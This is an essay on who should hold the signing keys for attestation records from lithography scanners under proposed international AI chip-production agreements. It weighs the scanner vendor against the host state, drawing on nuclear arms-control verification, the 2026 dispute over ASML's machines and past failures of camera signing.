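# Who should hold the signing keys for lithography tool attestation

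## Scanner records, digital signatures and the powers a key gives

Lithography tool attestation would be a way to check compliance with limits on the production of advanced computer chips. A lithography scanner projects circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs from which factories cut chips. Under this scheme, each scanner would log the wafers it exposed and add a digital signature to every entry, so that inspectors could detect later changes. Making a signature requires a secret number called a private key. Anyone who controls that key or related ones gains some power over the evidence.

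The idea is part of the debate over international agreements on artificial intelligence. Training the largest AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, so the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would track those chips from the factory onward and let a council of states limit how many are made worldwide each year. A state that accepted such a limit would want proof that its rivals were keeping to it, and the rivals would want to provide that proof without revealing their factories' secrets.

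The host is the state where the scanner is located, together with the factory operator. The monitor is the rival state or inspectorate that checks the host's compliance. An inspectorate is an international body that does this on behalf of all parties to the agreement. The vendor is the company that made the scanner and usually services it.

### What a scanner does and who makes one

ASML, the Dutch company that leads the industry, describes a scanner in *Lithography principles* as essentially a projector. The scanner shines light through a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of a chip, and its optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto a light-sensitive wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy, until copies cover the wafer and one layer is complete. According to ASML, a finished chip takes 100 or more such rounds.

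Modern scanners use either deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which prints the larger features, or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest. In an EUV scanner, the light reflects off the mask, and a further set of mirrors shrinks the image to a quarter of its size before it reaches the wafer. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* describes this path in detail. Developing EUV lithography took more than €6 billion of research over 17 years, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

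ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count that monopoly among the bottlenecks that make chip production feasible to monitor. The monopoly may not last, as Reuters reported a Chinese EUV prototype in December 2025. But *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that even according to that report, the machine would not be commercially viable before 2030.

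DUV scanners have more suppliers, since Nikon and Canon of Japan also sell them. But written testimony to the US House of Representatives (2025) described immersion DUV scanners, the most capable type, as coming almost exclusively from ASML. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Chinese chipmakers led by SMIC are buying these older scanners and repurposing them, and CNAS warned that such equipment can still produce advanced AI chips. Records from EUV scanners alone would miss chips made this way.

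If a factory's EUV scanners make N exposures in a year, and its manufacturing process needs L EUV exposures for each finished wafer, the factory cannot have finished more than N/L wafers that year. For example, a hypothetical factory with ten scanners, each making 500,000 exposures a year, and a process with 20 EUV exposures per wafer could finish at most 5,000,000/20, or 250,000 wafers. If the operator declared only 200,000, it would have to explain the other million exposures, perhaps as test wafers, rework or scrap.

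Half a million exposures a year is realistic for one scanner. Industry slides from EUV Litho (2023) show that 51 EUV scanners passed that number in 2022, up from one in 2020, so per-machine tallies already exist. The fastest scanner in the slides exposed more than 3,000 wafers in one day. If a day at that rate went unrecorded, it would hide 150 finished wafers on the 20-exposure process. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 whole chips of the largest size that one exposure can print (26 by 33 mm), so the missing day could hide almost 10,000 large chips. For comparison, the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Newer scanners are even faster. The trade journalist van Gerven reported over 220 wafers an hour for ASML's NXE:3800E, against 160 for its predecessor.

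A count alone cannot distinguish AI chips from phone processors, because both can come from the same production process. Scher and colleagues observe that finished AI chips are easy to recognise, for example by their large high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could sort the output at the end of the line. Alternatively, the record could include the mask's identity, but this would expose more of the host's business.

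A count also leaves out machines that nobody declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests looking for secret chip-making machines inside declared factories by inspecting the factories, checking building designs for hidden rooms, and monitoring purchases.

### One record, from sensor to verifier

Suppose a scanner exposes its 48,213th wafer of the year at 14:02. Its sensors register the wafer and the dose of light. Scanners such as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* already produce data of this sort, since they measure and correct for each wafer individually. The scanner's software would turn a small part of the data into an exposure record containing the machine's identity, the running number 48,213, the time, and any other details the agreement requires.

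The record then goes to a signing module, a small protected computer in or beside the scanner. The module computes a hash of the record, a short number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one character. It combines the hash with the device key, the private key that belongs to that scanner, to produce the signature s = Sign(d, H(m)), where m is the record, H the hash function and d the device key. Every private key has a matching public key, p, which anyone may know. The monitor checks the signature by running Verify(p, m, s), which returns "valid" or "invalid". With a sound signature method, nobody can in practice work out d from p, or produce a valid s without d.

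The monitor also needs to know that p belongs to a real scanner and not to a laptop in the operator's office. For this it relies on a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. Whoever holds a separate private key, the issuing key, signs the certificate, and the monitor has to trust that holder.

Finally, the monitor looks for gaps in the record numbers, such as 48,212 and 48,214 arriving without 48,213. Each record can also include the hash of the one before it, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. These checks work against a host that lacks the device key, but a host with the key could rebuild and re-sign the whole year's records. The monitor would detect this only if it had already received a recent hash to compare.

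A valid signature therefore shows that someone used the private key matching p and that nobody has changed the record since. It does not show that the record was true. If the operator feeds the sensor a false signal or disconnects it while wafers pass, or if the software skips every tenth wafer, the module will sign a false record and the signature will be valid. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), on secure processors, divides attestation into proof that the hardware is legitimate and proof of which software it has loaded. It adds that securing the key does not prove that the hardware matches its design.

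Physical access makes matters worse, because the host has the scanner in its own building for years. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) argues that an owner with unlimited access to an AI chip can undermine its attestation, so inspectors should examine a sample of chips for tampering. There are far fewer scanners than AI chips, so inspectors could plausibly examine every scanner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that once someone extracts the private key from a chip that attests its own location, another device can pose as that chip. A laptop with a scanner's key could likewise pose as the scanner.

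### Five powers and four harms

"Holding the keys" runs together five powers, which different parties could hold.

The device key signs records. In a careful design, the signing module generates this key itself and never releases it, so nobody holds it, though whoever builds the module could arrange to keep a copy. The issuing key signs certificates, and its holder decides which device keys count as genuine.

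A device accepts new software only if it is signed with a software-approval key. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the hardware vendor typically has the power to approve software for computer chips. They add that if the parties do not trust the vendor, it may be feasible to transfer this power to a verifier by revoking keys.

Revoking a key means declaring it invalid, for example after a theft, so that monitors reject anything signed with it from then on. Signing is separate from encryption, which makes data unreadable without a decryption key. A record can be signed, encrypted, both or neither.

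Parties can misuse these powers in four ways. The host may forge records, for instance by leaving out 1,000 wafers that would take it over its limit. Another party may frame the host by producing valid-looking records of exposures that never happened. A party may spy on the factory, learning more about its volumes, customers or process settings than the agreement allows. A party may also disable the system, so that records no longer arrive or pass the checks. If the scanner's software will not run without a working signature, production stops too.

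The table sets out what each power makes possible in the wrong hands.

| Power | Host forges records | Another party frames the host | A party spies on the factory | A party stops the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing records | Yes | Yes | Only through hidden messages | Yes, by refusing to sign |
| Issuing certificates | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, by vouching for a false recipient of encrypted data | Yes, by refusing to certify replacement modules |
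| Approving software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revoking keys | Indirectly, by leaving a stolen key valid | Indirectly, by making records unusable | No | Yes |
| Reading encrypted data | No | No | Yes | Only if nobody else can read the records |

The power to approve software is the broadest of the five. Its holder can install a program that omits wafers from the records, invents them, sends out extra data or fails. As long as the module runs, every false record will carry a valid signature from the genuine device key. A scheme that protected the device key but not software approval would leave the larger risk in place.

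The issuing key is nearly as useful for forgery and framing, since its holder can create a key on an office computer and certify it as the scanner's. This is easier to catch, though, because the forger needs a second certificate for a machine that already has one. If every party receives a copy of each certificate, the duplicate should lead them to question it.

Signing allows spying only indirectly, through a subliminal channel, which is a message hidden inside a valid signature. A party that revokes a scanner's key leaves the host unable to prove its compliance. If the agreement treats missing records as a violation, that party can use revocation to frame the host. The parties could also share the signing powers through a quorum signature, which requires at least k of n key holders.

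### Two checks from nuclear arms control

Designers of nuclear disarmament treaties have worked on a similar problem for decades, with radiation detectors in place of scanners. A detector has to give the monitor convincing evidence without revealing the design of the host's weapons. Brotz, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines the two checks that such equipment must pass in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*. In host certification, the host checks that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. (This is unrelated to the certificates described above.) In equipment authentication, the monitor checks that the equipment gives correct and complete data and that nobody has tampered with it. Brotz reduces both checks to the same test, which is whether the equipment performs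 the agreed functions and no others.

One device has to pass both checks because either check is easy to pass if the other party's needs are ignored. A signing module that sent nothing out would suit the host but be useless to the monitor, and one that streamed all the raw sensor data would give the monitor everything it could want but also reveal the factory's process.

The compromise in arms control is an information barrier. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) describes it as technology and procedures that keep classified measurements from the monitor but give the monitor full knowledge of how the equipment turns them into an unclassified result. The United States demonstrated one at Los Alamos in August 2000. For a scanner, the barrier would sit between the machine's detailed data on each wafer and the few fields of the exposure record.

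Functional tests are not enough to authenticate a device. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, explain that such tests find bad designs and broken parts but cannot reveal a "hidden switch", a covert feature that someone triggers only when it is useful. A scanner with such a switch could count wafers correctly during every inspection and skip some afterwards. Kouzes and Fuller recommend simple components, complete documentation, seals, and rebuilding the software from its source code to compare it with the installed version. They consider random selection perhaps the most powerful tool. The parties procure many identical units, and the monitor randomly picks some for use and takes others home to dismantle.

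EUV scanners cost too much for anyone to buy spares to take apart, but a signing module could be cheap enough. That is a good reason to make the module a separate, simple unit rather than part of the scanner's main computer. The monitor would still have to check the sensor and its link to the module in place. It would also have to treat the scanner with some suspicion, whoever built it, because Brotz classes equipment by the last party to have sole control of it. A commercial machine that the host has bought and set up before inspectors arrive counts as host-provided.

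Fields use the word "authentication" differently. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) gives it two meanings: confidence that the equipment reports accurately, and assurance that the data came from that equipment in the right time window and was not altered later. According to Kouzes and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, uses the word for data. Digital signatures help authenticate data but do little to show that the equipment reports accurately.

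Private keys make the two checks harder to reconcile. The monitor can rely on a device key only if the host cannot read it. But the host must confirm that the module performs only the agreed functions, and it has to do so without seeing that key.

### What the AI agreement proposals ask of chip factories

Scher and Thiergart rely mostly on people and cameras. They note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors would use continuous monitoring, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that each factory has the capacity it claims, puts the required security features into its chips and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as high within a year. They would also have intelligence agencies and an international body track important equipment and materials, including EUV scanners, and rate the feasibility of that as medium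 over one to three years. This tracking would show where a scanner is but not how many wafers it has exposed.

Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier confirm the location and owner of randomly sampled AI chips, from manufacture to destruction. Most of their technical detail covers the monitoring devices in data centres, but their rules for vetting those devices would suit a scanner's signing module equally well. Under these rules, all parties would use the same simple, open design, and the host would scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

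The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues covers factories in the most detail. Its Article VI requires a technical body to coordinate monitoring of AI chip factories and their key inputs, beginning with fabrication, and halts AI chip production wherever monitoring is not feasible. Any transfer of AI chip-making equipment between member states needs the consensus of an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The council may also cap annual production. The commentary on the article names EUV scanners among the inputs to monitor first. However, the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written, and the article does not mention keys.

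Other proposals are similarly general. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections to confirm that a factory makes no more than a set number of chips, or only authorised designs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes working through the few leading chipmakers and checking their products by independent teardown. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals, including those by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues. Six of the eight track chip production, three inspect factories and two cap output. The comparison has no category for records signed by production tools.

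None of these proposals appears to assign a lithography tool's keys to anyone. Nobody is known to operate an attestation scheme for scanners today, and no detailed design for one seems to be public. The closest is Baker and colleagues' remark about moving software approval from the vendor to a verifier, but it concerns AI chips. Evidence about who should hold a scanner's keys therefore has to come from related fields, such as nuclear monitoring and secure computing.

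## The case for the scanner vendor

The simplest arrangement would leave the keys with the company that builds the scanner. ASML, Nikon or Canon would put a signing module in each machine, certify its device key, approve its software and revoke the key when the machine is retired. No one seems to have argued for this at length, but most of the case for it comes from how ASML already works.

### What the vendor already knows and does

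*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of components in an EUV scanner at over 100,000, or roughly 700,000 with the parts inside its subsystems. An exposure record is only as reliable as the sensor signals behind it. Outsiders would struggle to choose the right signals, but the vendor's engineers know which ones the machine cannot do without. If the module takes its dose reading from the same sensor that the scanner uses to control the exposure, an operator who tampers with that sensor also spoils the wafer. A separate counter that inspectors added later would be easier to fool.

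The vendor could also compare the records with the wear on the machine. An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. At 220 wafers an hour, 1,000 unrecorded wafers would take about four and a half hours and up to 800 million droplets. A service engineer who found the light source more worn than expected from the records would have reason to ask why. Calibration and testing also use droplets, so this comparison would catch only large omissions.

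The vendor's second advantage is access. According to Gilli and colleagues, ASML has roughly 10,000 customer-support engineers inside its customers' factories, working twelve-hour shifts day and night. Each trains for nearly a year before working on a machine unsupervised. An inspectorate would have to find people with similar skills and persuade the host to admit them, whereas the vendor's staff are already there. They also see a great deal of data; ASML (2026) describes systems that generate terabytes of it, along with error logs and service records that help engineers trace faults. A host that already shares such information with its vendor would reveal little more by letting the vendor certify a wafer counter.

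The vendor also has a lot to lose. ASML's market value was around $700 billion in June 2026 (Loizos, 2026, *The US says ASML’s top chip tool may be in China*). A single EUV scanner costs about $180 million, and the newest type about $380 million. If ASML framed a factory or leaked its production figures to a competitor, every other buyer would have to worry that ASML might do the same to them.

This commercial incentive protects the host better than the monitor, though, because the vendor's customers are the same factories that the agreement would monitor. They would punish a vendor that framed them or leaked their secrets, but they have much less reason to punish one that helped a factory hide 1,000 wafers. Governments would have to impose that penalty, for instance by withholding export licences.

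### Issuing keys, from manufacture to retirement

Computer makers already do much of what a scanner vendor would have to do. Many laptops contain a security chip whose key the chip's manufacturer certified at the factory, and the IEEE 802.1AR standard describes how manufacturers can give network devices a permanent signed identity. A scheme for scanners could follow the same pattern.

Before building the first module, the vendor creates an issuing key, v, on a protected computer with no network connection, and gives the matching public key to every party to the agreement. On the production line, each signing module generates its own device key, d, and reveals only the public key, p. The vendor sends the module a random number to sign, and a correct answer proves that the module holds d. The vendor then signs the certificate:

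C = Sign(v, H(scanner number, module number, p, date))

It enters the certificate in a register that all the parties can read, which would expose duplicates.

The vendor then tests the module, perhaps by exposing 500 wafers in front of the monitor's representatives and checking that it produces exactly 500 records, and takes the scanner apart for shipping. At the customer's factory, the vendor's engineers rebuild the machine, seal the module and its link to the sensor, and have the module sign an opening record with the location, the software version and the current count. The monitor has both public keys, so from then on the records can go straight to it without passing through the vendor.

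Service visits are harder to get right, because every repair is a chance to swap something. When the vendor updates the software, it signs the new version with the software-approval key, and the module records the hashes of the old and new versions. Those hashes mean little to the other parties unless they could examine the software beforehand.

If a module fails after record 48,213, an engineer fits a new one with its own device key. The new certificate names the module it replaces and starts the count at 48,214. The vendor revokes the old certificate from that point, so earlier records remain valid. Until the new module is running, the factory must either stop the scanner or expose wafers without records. A six-hour repair at 220 wafers an hour would leave 1,320 wafers unrecorded. Keeping a certified spare on site would shorten the gap, but somebody would have to guard it, since it could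 also sign records.

When a scanner retires, its module signs a final count, an engineer erases the key, and the vendor marks the machine as retired in the register. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Loizos that every EUV machine the company had shipped was either in use with a monitored customer or had come back after dismantling. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of the returned parts against the register.

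### Machines already in factories

A scheme that covered only new scanners would miss most of the world's capacity for years. ASML counted 314 EUV scanners in operation in June 2026, and The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* mentions hundreds of DUV machines in China alone.

The vendor could create the keys for these scanners at its plant, carry the sealed modules to each factory and fit them during planned maintenance. If ten teams each fitted one module a week, they would finish the 314 EUV scanners in about 31 weeks. The vendor could start sooner with a software update that signs records using a key in the scanner's existing computer. This would protect much less, because the host has had the computer in its building for years.

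A new module cannot verify how the scanner was used before the module was fitted. Its starting count would come from a counter that the host might have altered, and the scanner itself would be treated as host-provided under Brotz's rule about sole control. Engineers would need to compare the scanner's sensors and wiring with the original build records, which belong to the vendor. The vendor would therefore have to help fit the modules even if somebody else held the keys.

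The vendor would not have access to some machines. A factory may run a second-hand DUV scanner without a service contract, and a bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict ASML's servicing of DUV scanners in China.

A bigger difficulty is that China is starting to build its own scanners. Gilli and colleagues report that five Chinese lithography machines were due for delivery to several chipmakers in 2026, though they consider the technology still in development. If every vendor certifies its own machines, a Chinese company would certify the Chinese-made scanners in Chinese factories, and the monitor would be relying on a vendor that isn't independent of the host. The case for the vendor depends on the market staying roughly as it is, with Dutch and Japanese companies supplying factories in other countries.

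### The accusation against ASML

In June 2026 ASML had to defend its account of where its machines were, after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its senior executives in a series of meetings that an EUV scanner might be in China, where ASML has never been allowed to sell one. Bloomberg reported the meetings, and *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarised the dispute on 19 June. Senior US officials, speaking anonymously, said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith. They referred to exports of EUV-related components and of equipment for transporting the scanners, but declined to show evidence because it was too sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof of a complete machine in China.

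ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, drawing on Bloomberg's account, describes a presentation ASML circulated internally that listed 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. According to the presentation, the scanners communicate continuously with ASML, which can therefore detect interruptions, unusual activity and lost connections. Customers also cannot dismantle, move and reinstall a scanner without ASML's help. Publicly, ASML pointed out that the machine is roughly the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing.

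These are good reasons to doubt that a whole scanner reached China. According to The Economist, many industry experts thought it highly unlikely, but some of them believed that related components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. ASML's denial does not rule this out, since it covers only what ASML itself shipped, and only parts specially designed for EUV machines. The Economist also quoted people briefed on the American claim as calling it "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

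On 23 June a member of the Dutch parliament, Hoogeveen, asked the government whether the US government had shared any concrete evidence with the Netherlands (Hoogeveen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de minister van Buitenlandse Handel*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in late June to argue that his country enforced its export controls strictly. On 2 July he told The Economist that the Dutch government was not then investigating the allegation, and declined to describe any conversations about it.

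Gilli and colleagues noted on 29 July that there was still no public evidence, and none appears to have emerged since. Fouquet was still answering the question in December, when he told the programme *Future Proof* that ASML cared greatly about its commercial credibility and knew the location and operating state of every EUV machine. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

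### What signed records could have settled

If all 314 operating scanners had contained signing modules, the Commerce Department could have sent each one a fresh random number and asked it to sign that number together with its latest wafer count. Valid answers from all of them would have shown that 314 certified keys were still in use.

Daily signed exposure records would have been stronger evidence. A 180-tonne machine that is shipped in pieces on several aircraft cannot expose thousands of wafers in Taiwan while it is on its way to China. Washington would also have had its own copy of the data, whereas only ASML receives its connection logs. A signature does not prove where a machine is, so somebody would still have had to visit the factories and match serial numbers. After one visit, though, an unbroken series of records would have made a later move hard to hide, as long as nobody had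 extracted the key.

The 26 retired machines would have sent nothing, and only a physical inspection could account for them. Components and transport equipment do not sign records either, yet the officials' most specific claims were about them.

Records would not have helped with a scanner that never reported. If ASML had secretly built a 341st machine and left it out of the register, nobody's record numbers would have shown a gap. The same is true of a Chinese-built scanner such as the reported prototype. The records cover only registered scanners, and the American suspicion may have concerned an unregistered one.

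An audit of parts could narrow that difference. Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV scanners and Trumpf makes the lasers, so inspectors could compare their deliveries, allowing for spares, with the 340 machines that ASML says it has built. ASML would then need false figures from both suppliers to hide another machine. This audit requires access to company accounts but no signing keys.

A more basic problem with relying on the vendor in a dispute like this one is that the officials suspected ASML itself. ASML could use the issuing key to certify a stand-in for a missing scanner, so anyone who believes it is acting in bad faith has no reason to accept its certificates. The monitor's representatives could make a false certificate much harder to pass off by watching the vendor create each key and enter it in the shared register, but this would work by taking away the vendor's sole control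 over issuing.

The episode counts less against vendors than it may seem to, because the accuser never showed its evidence. The Economist reported that some European officials and executives worried that Washington was trying to push ASML into moving more of its business to the United States. An accuser that wants leverage may reject any answer, whoever signed it. The Dutch government found no reason to open an investigation. Even so, ASML gave an exact count and a plausible technical explanation, and its chief executive still had to defend them more than five months later. A rival state is unlikely to accept a vendor's word without records it can check.

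### Canon and Nikon as keepers of keys

Two of the three scanner vendors, Canon and Nikon, have already tried to build trustworthy signing into another product. In the 2000s they sold professional cameras that could sign photographs, along with software to check the pictures for later alterations.

Both systems failed. In November 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras, and published doctored photographs that Canon's software accepted as originals. In April 2011 it announced the same result for Nikon's system. ElcomSoft said Nikon had not responded to its warning.

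Nikon tried again in August 2025, releasing software that let its Z6III camera sign images under C2PA, an industry standard for recording a picture's origin and edits. Within weeks, a user got the camera to produce a valid signature for an image it had not taken, without extracting the private key. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked all the certificates it had issued.

The most important similarity between cameras and scanners is that the person who has the device may also want a false record. In other respects, scanners are easier to protect. Anybody can buy a few used cameras and take them apart in private, whereas scanners are few, very expensive and attended daily by the vendor's engineers. The early camera systems are also more than a decade old, and signing modules can now use chips designed to resist key extraction. Canon's and Nikon's camera divisions are separate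 from their lithography businesses, and ASML had no part in the camera systems. However, a state that wanted to forge wafer records could spend far more than ElcomSoft did.

The 2025 failure is more worrying, because a better-protected key would not have prevented it. The software in Nikon's camera signed something it should not have signed. A scanner's software would also have to handle unusual cases, such as test wafers, interrupted exposures and wafers that go through twice, and a mistake in any of them could let real production pass as something else. A vendor's knowledge of its machine should reduce such mistakes, but Nikon presumably knew its camera well and still made one.

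Nikon's remedy would also be much more disruptive if applied to scanners. Photographers lost the credentials on genuine pictures. If ASML revoked every scanner certificate at once, its customers would have no valid way to report their production until engineers had recertified hundreds of machines, and under a strict agreement they might all count as violators. ASML would be reluctant to do that to its best customers, and while it hesitated, the monitor would rely on signatures that somebody might be able to forge.

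Employees are another weak point. Gore-Langton recalls a 2018 US court ruling that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen the company's secrets. Fouquet told Loizos that ASML years ago barred some employees, including its staff in China, from seeing EUV technology. Access to an issuing key would need to be limited to far fewer people than access to that technology. Protected hardware can stop an employee from copying the key, but anyone authorised to use it alone could still certify a false scanner. The vendor would need to require several employees to approve each certificate, and the monitor would need a way to confirm that it did.

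## The case for the host state

A host state that accepts a limit on its chip production still has to decide whose electronics to allow into its factories. A signing module from the vendor or the monitor would be a sealed foreign computer attached to some of the country's most valuable machines. It would hold a signing key that the host could not read, and it would send messages abroad several times a minute. If a foreign party also held the software-approval key, it could change what the module did after the host had inspected it. The host could avoid these risks by supplying the module and keeping the keys itself.

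The need to protect the factory's secrets strengthens the host state's case. Exposure records could help a competitor estimate costs, and a sudden rise in output could reveal a military order. This concern isn't limited to China, since the United States would presumably refuse a module with a Chinese key in a factory in Arizona.

Arms-control specialists take this kind of objection seriously. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, Marleau (2015), who worked at Sandia, told American and Chinese experts in Beijing that a host would worry about malicious code in any digital equipment and would want to own the equipment and vet it strictly. Marleau left open how an inspector could then trust the code, but listed "Encryption and digital keys?" as a possible answer.

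### Choosing a module from a shared pool

The most developed answer comes from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, start from the problem that each side wants to be the last to inspect the equipment in private, the host for its certification and the monitor for its authentication. Whoever goes last could undo the other's work. Their procedure has six steps:

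1. Both sides design the equipment together, and each keeps an identical copy of the agreed design.
2. The host inspects several finished units and certifies them as safe to use in its facility.
3. The monitor picks one unit at random for use and at least one more to take home. The rest become spares under joint seal.
4. The monitor examines the units it took home, in any way it likes.
5. Both sides test the chosen unit together in the host's facility.
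6. They use it for the inspection.

The host gets the last private look at the unit that goes into its facility, but it does not know in advance which unit that will be. Suppose it presents 12 signing modules for one scanner, and the monitor installs one and dismantles two. If the host has secretly altered t of them, the chance that an altered module goes into the scanner while both dismantled ones are clean is

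(t/12) × ((12 − t)/11) × ((11 − t)/10)

The host's best choice is to alter four modules, which gives it about a 17% chance of success. The monitor would find an altered module about 58% of the time, assuming dismantling always exposes the change. A host that tried this on ten scanners would almost certainly be caught.

Private keys complicate the procedure. If the modules already contained their device keys at step 2, the host could copy the keys during its inspection. Each module would therefore have to generate its key after the monitor had chosen that module, with both sides present. Joint testing should be easier than it is with warheads. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to imagine how a monitor could put a known radioactive test object into a detector without the host knowing which object it was, whereas both sides can count the wafers going into a scanner.

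The procedure also depends on the monitor guarding the chosen unit until the inspection, which MacArthur and colleagues call extremely difficult inside a host's facility. A radiation detector might need guarding for days, but a signing module would stay in the factory for years. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement, and leave aside a host that intends to cheat.

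The work of MacArthur and colleagues gives the host a good reason to refuse a foreign key, but no right to install its own. They would forbid the monitor to supply a "black box", meaning any part that the host does not fully understand, and the slides for the same talk add "No secret keys". But they list the same two prohibitions for equipment from the host. Read literally, the ban on secret keys would exclude digital signatures altogether, since every signature needs a private key. A more practical reading is that neither side may bring in a key that the other cannot account for.

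### Reasons to expect a backdoor

Host states have grounds to be suspicious of foreign technology suppliers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a Washington think tank, Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance confirmed what many in China already believed about the risks of depending on US technology suppliers, and strengthened an existing campaign for "secure and controllable" technology in sensitive sectors.

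One precedent bears directly on signing modules. The US National Security Agency (NSA) put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, as Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recalls. Random numbers matter because many signature methods need a fresh one each time. In ECDSA, a widely used method, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = (H(m) + r·d)/k

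where H(m) is the hash of the record, d the device key and k the fresh random number (the arithmetic is modulo a known prime). Anyone who can predict k can rearrange this to get d = (s·k − H(m))/r. A module with a rigged random number generator would therefore give away its device key in its first signature, and the host would see only normal records. Methods that calculate k from the record and the key remove this particular danger, provided that the module really uses them.

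A second suspicion lasted much longer but now looks mistaken. ECDSA relies on published mathematical curves. The ones in the American standard of 2000 came from starting numbers, or seeds, that the NSA had supplied without explanation. A public formula hashes each seed to fix part of the curve. Critics worried that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The best available account of the seeds' origin was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise, and then forgotten the wording.

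Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had fed the current time. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the algorithm independently and got the same seeds. Even if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion candidates. The best-known proposal for how the agency could have rigged the curves required 70 bits, about a trillion times as many, so a backdoor is now much less plausible. Nobody has worked out why roughly half of the valid seeds went unpublished, but Valsorda allowed for that in the estimate.

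A Chinese official need not take an American AI company's word for this, because anyone can run the calculation. But it took 26 years to clear up a question about the published seeds for NIST's elliptic curves, even though *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) had already distinguished them from the generator that the NSA did backdoor. A host state would want any such question about a foreign module answered before installing it. The question about the seeds would hardly have arisen if both sides had watched the NSA choose them, and the same precaution would suit the keys in a scanner.

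### Chinese chips, algorithms and law

China has already built its own version of much of what a scanner scheme would need. Many laptops elsewhere have a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). China's counterpart is the trusted cryptography module (TCM), and the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing interface specification of trusted cryptography module* (2020) defines its interface. The contents list of a related standard, published by the translation service Code of China, includes operations for creating identity keys and obtaining certificates. A scanner's signing module would perform the same basic functions. The difference between the two systems affects ordinary products. According to Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*, the company does not support a server's built-in TPM in mainland China, where customers can add a TCM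 or TPM on a separate card.

China also has a national signature algorithm, SM2, which uses elliptic curves as ECDSA does. *SM Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (2021), published by the internet standards body IETF, describes SM2 and its companion algorithms as becoming mandatory in China, though the IETF does not recommend them. Since the algorithm is public, a foreign monitor could check SM2 signatures without holding any Chinese secret. The monitor might still distrust the choice of curve, as critics distrusted the NSA's choice.

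Chinese law used to prohibit the sale or use of foreign encryption products in China, according to the slides *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015). The current statute, the National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), appears to lift most of those restrictions, as *China Enacts Encryption Law* explained on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The state still has several chances to refuse foreign keys under the current law, though the law does not ban them.

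The law's definition of cryptography includes authentication, so it would cover a module that only signed records. If the authorities designated the factory as critical infrastructure, any purchase of such a module that might affect national security would need a government review. An operator that skipped the review would have to stop using the product and pay one to ten times its price. Rules in force since August 2025 also require operators of critical infrastructure to use tested and certified cryptographic products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Public Security issued Regulations*. The signing module would probably need certification, because the official catalogue includes digital-signature and key-management products, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

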